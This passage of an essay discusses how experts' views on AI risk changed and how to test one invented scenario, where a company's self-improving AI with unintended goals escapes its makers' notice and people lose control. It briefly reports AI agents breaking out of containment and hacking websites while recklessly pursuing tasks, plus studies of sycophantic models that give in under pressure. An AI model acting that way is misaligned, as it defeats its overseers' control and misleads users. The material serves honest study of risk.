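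That August, Bengio wrote that ChatGPT had led him to cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years. He also described how hard it is for researchers to accept that their life's work could do great harm. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, saw the same chatbots and still thought the risk was effectively zero.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) called himself "moderately bearish in the short term". Eleven months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He had been struck by how quickly AI went from failing at school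 mathematics competitions to solving a Millennium Prize Problem.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still thinks AI models are held back by how poorly they learn. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize Problems but can't be his video editor. The mathematics alone wouldn't have changed his forecast, but he added the premise that AI research resembles mathematics, because a computer can check many of its results. If so, AI that is good at little else could speed up its own improvement until its other weaknesses disappear.

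One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that finding measures of success that an AI system can't game is most of the work. The CRUX experiment supports her claim, because its agents did all the engineering for two research papers and still wrote poor ones.

Other people also influenced Patel. He had spent three months debating the question, on his podcast and off it, and he thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of the essay. Patel probably couldn't separate Larsen's influence from the theorem's.

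Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was already coming to expect enormous changes within months rather than years when he heard Christiano's interview. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) says the interview pushed him further because the words of such a respected researcher carry "considerable weight". This is reasonable, but onlookers should be careful when they count opinions. If ten people shorten their forecasts because Christiano did, their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than Christiano's opinion alone.

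### People who had said what would change their minds

In 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, bet against AI being able to write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported in August 2026 that he had conceded. His case is unusually clear because he said in advance what would prove him wrong.

Most people's commitments are vaguer. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and many other computer scientists said the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved Millennium Prize Problems. He thinks that time has come, and he has no patience with people who respond to each new event by naming another that would *really* worry them.

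His complaint is fair when aimed at people who named those events and then ignored them. But a skeptic who always said that the danger depends on an AI system's goals has no reason to panic over a theorem. The break-ins of 2026 are more relevant, though in the cases Anthropic described, the models were recklessly pursuing tasks that people had given them. Skeptics who never wrote down what would worry them can't show which kind they were.

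### People who hardly moved

Two weeks after his essay came out, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed on. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that within three years AI would set off an explosion of progress by improving its own software, without more computing power. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan. They also disagreed about how strongly the good behaviour of today's AI systems suggests that much more powerful ones will treat people well.

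Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he still seems skeptical next to Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027. But Erdil has probably changed his forecast too. When Patel interviewed him and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu in 2025, one part of the conversation was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", which would mean about 2055. If "AGI" and "full automation" mean roughly the same thing, Erdil has brought his forecast forward by about 15 years.

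People who became less worried are harder to find. Six did at Harvard, and six concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration lowered their estimates, several because governments and the public had responded better than they expected. In 2021, Yudkowsky had told Tallinn not to expect much from institutions even after an AI disaster, because they had changed so little after Covid. A government announcement that disappointed someone hoping for a treaty could still reassure someone who had expected nothing.

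### Why published conversions mislead

Published accounts can give a misleading picture of how people's views on AI risk have changed. People whose views changed dramatically have more to write about than people whose estimate went from 5% to 4%, and those who stop worrying about AI may stop writing about it. Suppose 50 people become much more worried and 50 become much less worried. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second publish their reasons, readers will see 25 people who became more worried and 5 who became less worried. They may conclude that the evidence for worrying is overwhelming, even though it moved equal numbers of people each way.

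People may also give the wrong reasons for changing their minds, even when they are honest. A scientist may remember the theorem and forget the friend who explained why it mattered, or may think the theorem is a more respectable reason to give. A bet like Litt's can confirm what someone used to believe and when they gave it up, but not everything that changed their mind.

### Where do the arguments part?

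*Why They Disagree* used several language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI into separate premises. The models then compared over 9,000 pairs of arguments about existential risk, one optimistic and one pessimistic in each pair, and looked for the "root" disagreements, those that didn't depend on any other. On average, 40% of these were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts, and 11% about values.

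One of the pairs was LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

Values therefore play a small part (11%), though the true share may be higher because guests may leave their values unsaid. The models tried to infer unstated premises, but they could only work from what people said on a podcast. If most of the dispute is about causes and forecasts, evidence could in principle settle it, so it is puzzling that so many informed people still disagree.

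Unfamiliarity with the arguments probably explains only a little of the skepticism about AI risk. In the survey of 111 experts, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% (0.23 squared) of the variation in that opinion. The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration read about AI risk for weeks and barely changed their views.

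Other explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Different starting assumptions | The same evidence moves both sides in the same direction and leaves them far apart |
| Distrust of long arguments | Skeptics ignore theory but respond to demonstrations |
| Deference | People change their minds soon after someone they respect does, and ignore the other camp's experts |
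| Identity | People admit more doubt anonymously than under their own names |
| Incentives | People's views change when their jobs do |

Different starting assumptions can explain a great deal of the disagreement, even if everyone is being reasonable. If a skeptic puts the risk at 0.1% and a worried person puts it at 20%, and both see something that is three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't, the skeptic should go to 0.3% and the worried person to 43%. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them has more than doubled. Erdil and Patel also fit this pattern on timing, since both now expect powerful AI sooner than they did but still disagree. Starting assumptions don't explain why people started so far apart, though.

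Skeptics of AI risk probably distrust theories about systems that nobody has built yet, even short ones, more than they distrust long arguments. Either kind of distrust would fit Hinton and Bengio, who could have read the case for worry years earlier but changed their minds when they saw what chatbots could do. Length itself seems unimportant, because on Fridman's podcast pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. A listener who gave each premise an independent 90% chance of being true would give the average pessimistic argument a 54% chance of having only true premises, and the average optimistic one a 56% chance.

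Deference is hard to separate from shared evidence. Patel, Christiano and Häggström all went public within five days in November 2026, shortly after METR's report. They may have influenced one another or noticed the same progress. The 2023 collaboration offers better evidence, because both camps expected to learn most from people like themselves changing their minds, and most skeptics would have ignored a change among safety researchers.

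People who defer also have to choose whom to trust. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of AI progress. He had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, experts had done somewhat better, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. This is a good reason to listen to company leaders about the speed of progress, but not about safety, where they have more to gain from being believed.

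Nobody seems to have tested the role of identity directly. The expert survey notes that people have begun to call each other "doomers" and "accelerationists", and *Why They Disagree* warns that disputes now about forecasts could become conflicts of identity. Comparing the same people's signed and anonymous estimates would be an easy way to check whether this has begun.

The evidence on incentives is mixed. On a five-point scale, experts working in industry rated the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI 3.57 on average, while safety researchers rated it 1.57. Both groups' answers suit their jobs, but people also choose jobs that suit their beliefs. Industry staff were also slightly less likely than safety researchers to think that safety work wastes time, which we wouldn't expect if self-interest explained their answers. The survey included only about 18 industry staff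 and 10 safety researchers.

Hinton waited until he had left Google to speak freely, so an employer can affect what people say even when it doesn't affect what they believe. But Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board when he told Patel that AI companies should pause some of their research. Researchers could ask the same people for anonymous estimates of AI risk every year and see whose views change after they move between a university, an AI company and a safety institute.

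## How would you put one AI scenario through these tests?

Someone writing a single scenario needs to know whether it holds up to a skeptic's objections. The example below applies the main methods, in order, to the four-step scenario. The author, the skeptic and all their numbers are invented.

This author is less worried than the one who arrived at 7%. He gives each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

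| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. A company automates its own AI research | 70% |
| 2. The resulting system has goals its makers did not intend | 40% |
| 3. The makers do not notice in time | 30% |
| 4. Society fails to respond before people lose control | 50% |

$$0.7 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.042$$

He writes down the 4.2%, a date (2040) and a sentence of reasons for each step before he talks to anyone.

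### What the author can do alone

He starts with a pre-mortem on the step he thinks likeliest. He assumes that it is 2040 and no company ever automated its research, and after twenty minutes he has written:

- After an accident, governments made a person approve every large training run, and approvals took weeks.
- AI systems did 95% of the hours, but people did the other 5%, and that set the pace.
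- I believed the companies' own figures for how much they had automated. They were counting lines of code.

The last reason is a fault in his own thinking, so he rechecks his wording. "Nearly all the work" could mean nearly all the hours or nearly all the decisions. He rewrites the step to require that AI systems choose, run and interpret at least 90% of the company's experiments for three months. He had meant this from the start, so he leaves the probability at 70%.

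He then spends an evening building the best objection he can to each step:

| Step | Objection | His answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No program can score whether an experiment was worth doing, so people will go on choosing them | A company may accept worse choices if it gets them a hundred times faster |
| 2 | Training rewards finished tasks, so a system with some other aim would do worse and lose that aim | Only if the other aim gets in the way during training |
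| 3 | A company runs millions of copies, so even a rare slip will show up in its records | None yet |
| 4 | Data centres need electricity and staff, and a government can cut off both in a day | Officials first have to agree that there is an emergency |

The third objection worries him. If a system reveals its real goal once in a million tasks, and the company gives it 100 million tasks a month, somebody could find about 100 slips a month. He looks for a skeptic who doubts that step.

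### The skeptic corrects his summary

He sends her one sentence and asks what is wrong with it: "You think the makers will notice bad goals in time because inspection tools are improving quickly."

She replies that she doesn't have much faith in the tools, because a company in a hurry will skip the inspection. She relies instead on outsiders, since customers, rivals and security researchers will all use the system and each gains something by exposing a fault.

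He tries again: "You think outsiders will find the fault even if the makers never look for it." She says that is closer, but outsiders can only find faults in a system they can use. If the company keeps the system for its own research, her argument doesn't apply.

His third version includes that condition, and she tells him he can publish it under her name. That saves him the month he had planned to spend reading about inspection tools.

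In *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026), the philosopher Kelvin McQueen and the physicist Markus Müller recommend this kind of supervision for disputes that no experiment can readily settle. The critic of a theory builds the strongest version of it and practises defending it, while the theory's advocate checks the result. The advocate also checks the critic's objections for misunderstandings. McQueen and Müller tried this in two projects, swapping roles for the second.

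The skeptic is the critic here, so she also has to state the author's scenario. She writes that a company loses control of a system because nobody noticed in time that it was dangerous. The author is about to approve her summary when he wonders what would happen if somebody *had* noticed. The outsider would tell the company, and a company three months ahead of its nearest rival might decide to keep going and fix the fault later. Neither the author nor the skeptic had thought about this, although the worse ending of *AI 2027* begins in much the same way.

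### The revised scenario

The author accepts that outsiders matter. He thinks there is a 25% chance that the company will keep the system to itself, and in that case he stands by his 30% for step 3. If outsiders can use it, he lowers the figure to 10%. His new estimate for the step is half the old one:

$$0.25 \times 0.30 + 0.75 \times 0.10 = 0.15$$

The original route is now worth

$$0.7 \times 0.4 \times 0.15 \times 0.5 = 0.021.$$

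The new route shares the first two steps. Then the makers do find out in time (85%), they carry on anyway (12%), and society fails to stop them (70%):

$$0.7 \times 0.4 \times 0.85 \times 0.12 \times 0.7 \approx 0.020$$

The makers either find out in time or they don't, so he can add the probabilities of the two routes without double counting. The total is 4.1%.

The tests changed the estimated risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, but they made the scenario much better. In the first version, a guarantee that the makers would always find out in time would have reduced the risk to zero. In the second, the same guarantee removes the original route but makes the new one slightly more likely, leaving a risk of about 2.4%. A legislator who had read only the first version might have paid for inspections and assumed that was enough. The second gives her a reason to ask who can order a company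 to stop.

The two changes cancelled out by chance. The author would have reported 2.1% if he had stopped after revising for the skeptic's objection, and 5.8% if he had only looked for extra routes. The 12% and the 70% are also new, and nobody has challenged them yet.

### "Many things must go wrong" and "many things must go right"

Skeptics in the 2023 collaboration tended to list what would have to go wrong, while concerned participants tended to list what would have to go right. The worked scenario shows where each habit leads to mistakes.

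Four things must go wrong on the original route, and multiplying their probabilities is correct, but only for that route. Dividing one step into several can also easily make a route look safer. Suppose somebody splits step 3 into three parts, giving the tests, the staff and the customers each a 50% chance of missing the fault. Multiplying those gives 12.5%, but if all three would miss it for the same reason, like the safeguards in the skeptic's pre-mortem, the chance that they all miss it is still about 50%.

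On this route, people keep control if any one of the four steps doesn't happen. The opposite mistake is to assume they keep control only if none of the four happens. Someone who makes it with the same probabilities will multiply the chances that each step doesn't happen (30%, 60%, 70% and 50%), get 6.3%, and announce a 94% chance of disaster.

"Many things must go right" does apply to the list of routes, because people have to block every one. If there were ten independent routes worth 2% each, the total risk would be

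$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%.$$

So it is fair to ask a worried person to name the ten. The ten may also be less independent than they look, since one good law could block several.

### A statement they can both sign

The author and the skeptic look for a crux. He suggests an experiment in which inspectors search for planted goals, and she points out that he has forgotten her answer about tools. They settle on a question about secrecy: by the end of 2028, will a leading AI company have used a system for its own research for at least six months before anyone outside the company could test it?

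| | Chance of "yes" | Step 3 if yes | Step 3 if no | Step 3 now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 25% | 30% | 10% | 15% |
| Skeptic | 10% | 20% | 4% | 5.6% |

They are 9.4 points apart today. They would be 10 points apart after a yes and 6 after a no, and both think a no is more likely, so both expect to end up closer. Then they write and sign the following:

- A named arbiter will answer the question on 31 December 2028, and may answer "unclear".
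- If the answer is yes, the author will put step 3 at 30% and his total at 5.8%. The skeptic will put step 3 at 20%, and will stop citing outsiders as a reason for calm about systems that companies keep to themselves.
- If the answer is no, the author will put step 3 at 10% and his total at 3.5%, and the skeptic will put step 3 at 4%.
- Neither will use the answer as evidence about whether AI systems have unintended goals.
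- Both will publish the result, whoever it embarrasses.

The author's two totals, weighted by his own probabilities, average 4.1%, as they should. One scientist who spoke to Isch and colleagues advised people to record even their conditional beliefs and to "write everything down!" Another recommended agreements that serve "almost as a contract".

The statement concerns only one step, and even a yes would raise the author's total by less than two points. Robinson and colleagues raised this problem of peripheral tests. The author and the skeptic can at least see how peripheral their question is, because they have written down how far each answer would move them. They would need another question for step 2.

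### Which method to use when time is short

The costs in this table are rough, and assume that the people involved already know the subject:

| Method | Cost | It has failed if |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-mortem | An hour or two | Neither the wording nor any number has changed |
| Strengthening objections | An evening alone | The author can answer all of them easily |
| A summary the skeptic endorses | A few messages and one willing skeptic | She still rejects it after several drafts |
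| Search for cruxes | Two or three calls of an hour | No answer would move either person |
| Signed statement | A day, an arbiter and a wait of years | They can't agree on what the answer was |
| Blind imitation test | Dozens of people | Beginners pass as often as experts |
| Full adversarial collaboration | Months or years | They learn nothing that was not already in print |

If the author has one free afternoon and a skeptic who answers messages, he should write the summary, because it takes the least effort of the listed methods that let someone else tell him he is wrong. If he has no skeptic, he should do a pre-mortem on his likeliest step. Strengthening objections on his own ranks below that, because he both chooses the objections and judges his replies. A signed statement is worth the effort only if somebody will still care about the answer in two years.

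A collaboration can succeed even if the two sides still disagree at the end. McQueen and Müller call it successful if the advocate admits that the theory needs revising, or if the critic admits that a new and non-obvious argument answers the objection. If the advocate can answer every objection with arguments already in print, the objections were too weak and there is nothing worth publishing. By that standard, the author's run succeeded when he added the second route.

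### A language model as assistant

A language model is available at any hour, even when skeptics are busy. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to help real opponents. The project appeared in June 2026, 25 years after Barbara Mellers refereed the Linda experiments.

The new dispute was about how people judge crowds. People tend to overestimate the percentage of minority faces in a display, and two camps of researchers disagreed about whether they overestimate more when that group is also a minority where they live. The models extracted and organised each camp's claims from the published debate, helped find the central disagreements and drafted experiments. People then refined the drafts into two preregistered experiments that varied both the faces and the participants' communities. Participants overestimated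 more when the minority in the display was also a minority in their community, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

That outcome is better than those of most collaborations Isch and colleagues heard about. But nobody ran the same dispute without AI, so the models may have contributed little to the outcome. The dispute was also about a question that two experiments could answer. The opponents were real people throughout, and the models did work that an arbiter's assistant might have done.

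In *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026) used language models instead of people to argue for three theories of how the mind sorts things into categories, propose experiments and revise their models after each result. The data came from a simulation, so the researchers knew which theory was true. The system always found it when the data were clean. When more than 10% of the simulated answers were random, it could no longer recover one of the three theories, possibly because its method of writing models favoured the other two. A scenario author who uses language models to play skeptics, and finds that they all lose to the same argument, should consider whether the method favoured that argument. The author also can't check the result against a simulation in which the truth about 2040 is known.

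A model might do some of an arbiter's work. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) found that AI mediators calmed people down better than novice human mediators did, and suggested more trade-offs. Calming people down helps in any argument, while trade-offs help when people are dividing money. The author and the skeptic shouldn't settle on 10% for step 3 just because it lies between 15% and 5.6%.

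Drafting the joint statement seems a more suitable job. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* describes the Habermas Machine, a model that turns people's opinions into a group statement, which they then criticise and rank. Participants preferred its statements to human-written ones 56% of the time. Its drafts were clearer and presented the majority's position better, but were no better at including the minority's, so a lone skeptic among worried researchers should read such a draft carefully before signing it.

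### A language model as opponent

Playing the skeptic is harder, because the skeptic has to know which case to argue, argue it at full strength, and stick to it when the author pushes back.

Current models do well at the first. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) gave six models 220 questions with no agreed answer and forced each model to pick a side. When then asked for the best argument for a particular side, all six models made a strongly one-sided case, whether or not they had picked that side.

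The models behaved very differently when a user mentioned leaning one way and asked for help thinking the question through. On public policy, three of the six mostly followed the user's lean. Grok 4.6 pushed its own choice instead, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of replies. In 85% of the replies that criticised the user's position, the model didn't mention having a view of its own. An author who asks "What do you think of my scenario?" may therefore hear his own opinion again, or the model's opinion presented as neutral advice. He should ask for the strongest case against step 3 without saying which side he is on.

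An earlier experiment suggests that a model's own view does affect how well it argues. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models about 300 moral and other contested questions, and kept the 145 on which every model gave consistent answers. The models then debated one another, with a fifth model as judge, and won more often when they defended their original answer. Yet when another model compared individual arguments from the same debater, it rated those against the debater's own answer as clearer and more relevant.

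Both results depend on AI judges. In the debates, the judge picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, regardless of who was arguing, so it was probably biased. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Pradhan and colleagues measured how one-sided an argument was, not how persuasive it was. Still, an author who has one model argue both sides of his scenario shouldn't assume the winning side has the stronger case. He would do better to read the arguments one at a time and ignore the score.

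Knowing which case to argue is a bigger problem. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by five models with 1,039 essays people wrote for *New York Times* debates. Of the people's main arguments, 65% were unique within their debate, compared with 3% of the models'. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and giving up on total sterility, while one of the human writers discussed religious purification.

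Asking for variety helped. A typical model then found about half of the people's main arguments, and the five models together found 98% of those that several people had made and 68% of those that only one person had made. If an author wants a list of objections, it therefore helps to ask several models for many each. The list will probably include the standard objections but may miss an unusual one, which could be the reason a particular skeptic isn't worried. Describing that skeptic to the model may not be enough, because when Kim and colleagues gave the models a writer's main argument, biography and tone, the supporting reasons were still much less varied than people's.

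### Models that give in

The skeptic rejected the author's first two summaries, but a model might have accepted the first. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" made models change 4–11% of their answers, and asserting something false made them change 15–34%. Those questions had right answers. Nobody can look up whether an author defending a scenario is wrong, so he can push a model much harder.

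His choice of words may matter too. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that replacing one contested political term with another reversed the side that open-weight models took in 17% of comparisons and the side that closed models took in 4%. If the same is true of AI risk, a model playing the skeptic could respond differently to an author who writes "misaligned" than to one who writes "buggy".

Contradicting facts can also make a model abandon its role. In *When Roles Fail* (2026), models analysed political statements as charitable or critical advocates. A single contradicting fact was enough to make a model drop the charitable role, and one model then argued the opposite. A real skeptic who hears an awkward fact usually explains why it doesn't change her mind, and the scenario's author often needs that explanation most.

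*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) suggests a way to check for this. Its researchers simulated judges questioning a lawyer, then had the lawyer suddenly concede much of his case, reasoning that a real judge would object. The author could tell his AI skeptic the woman's actual view, then give it a false summary of it, such as "So you're relying on the inspection tools". If the skeptic agrees, he should stop using it.

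A model can also change the author's mind without representing skeptics well. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate GPT-4 or each other. When GPT-4 was given its opponent's age, politics and a few other details, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the cases where it and a human weren't equally persuasive. Without those details it had no clear advantage. A model could therefore win over an author by using his politics, which have no bearing on whether a company will notice a fault in time.

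### What only the skeptic can supply

A model can do much of the work. It can list the standard objections, look for loopholes in a question, draft the joint statement and remind everyone of the deadline. It can also play devil's advocate. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* points out that people who take on this role risk being disliked for it.

*Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, describes a system in which a group member privately tells a model their objection and the model presents it as its own. This would suit a junior employee who doubts the boss's scenario. The review also cites a study in which an AI devil's advocate meant mainly to challenge the majority had little effect on how well groups used AI advice.

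Unlike a model's approval, the skeptic's endorsement is evidence of what she believes. A model could easily have produced the argument about outsiders, perhaps in a list of fifty, but it couldn't have told the author that she relied on that one, or that she would drop it if the company kept the system to itself. A model's approval of his summary would have shown only that the summary sounded like something a skeptic might write.

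By signing, she also agrees that if the arbiter answers yes in December 2028, she will either raise her estimate for step 3 from 5.6% to 20% or explain publicly why she won't. A model's agreement wouldn't commit anyone to do this, and the company that made the model will probably have replaced it by then.

The author can easily test how much of this a model could take over. He writes one summary of the skeptic's view, has a model write another from her published work, and sends her both without saying which is which. If she keeps endorsing the model's version, he can let the model write the first draft from then on, though he would still have to ask her whether she endorses it.
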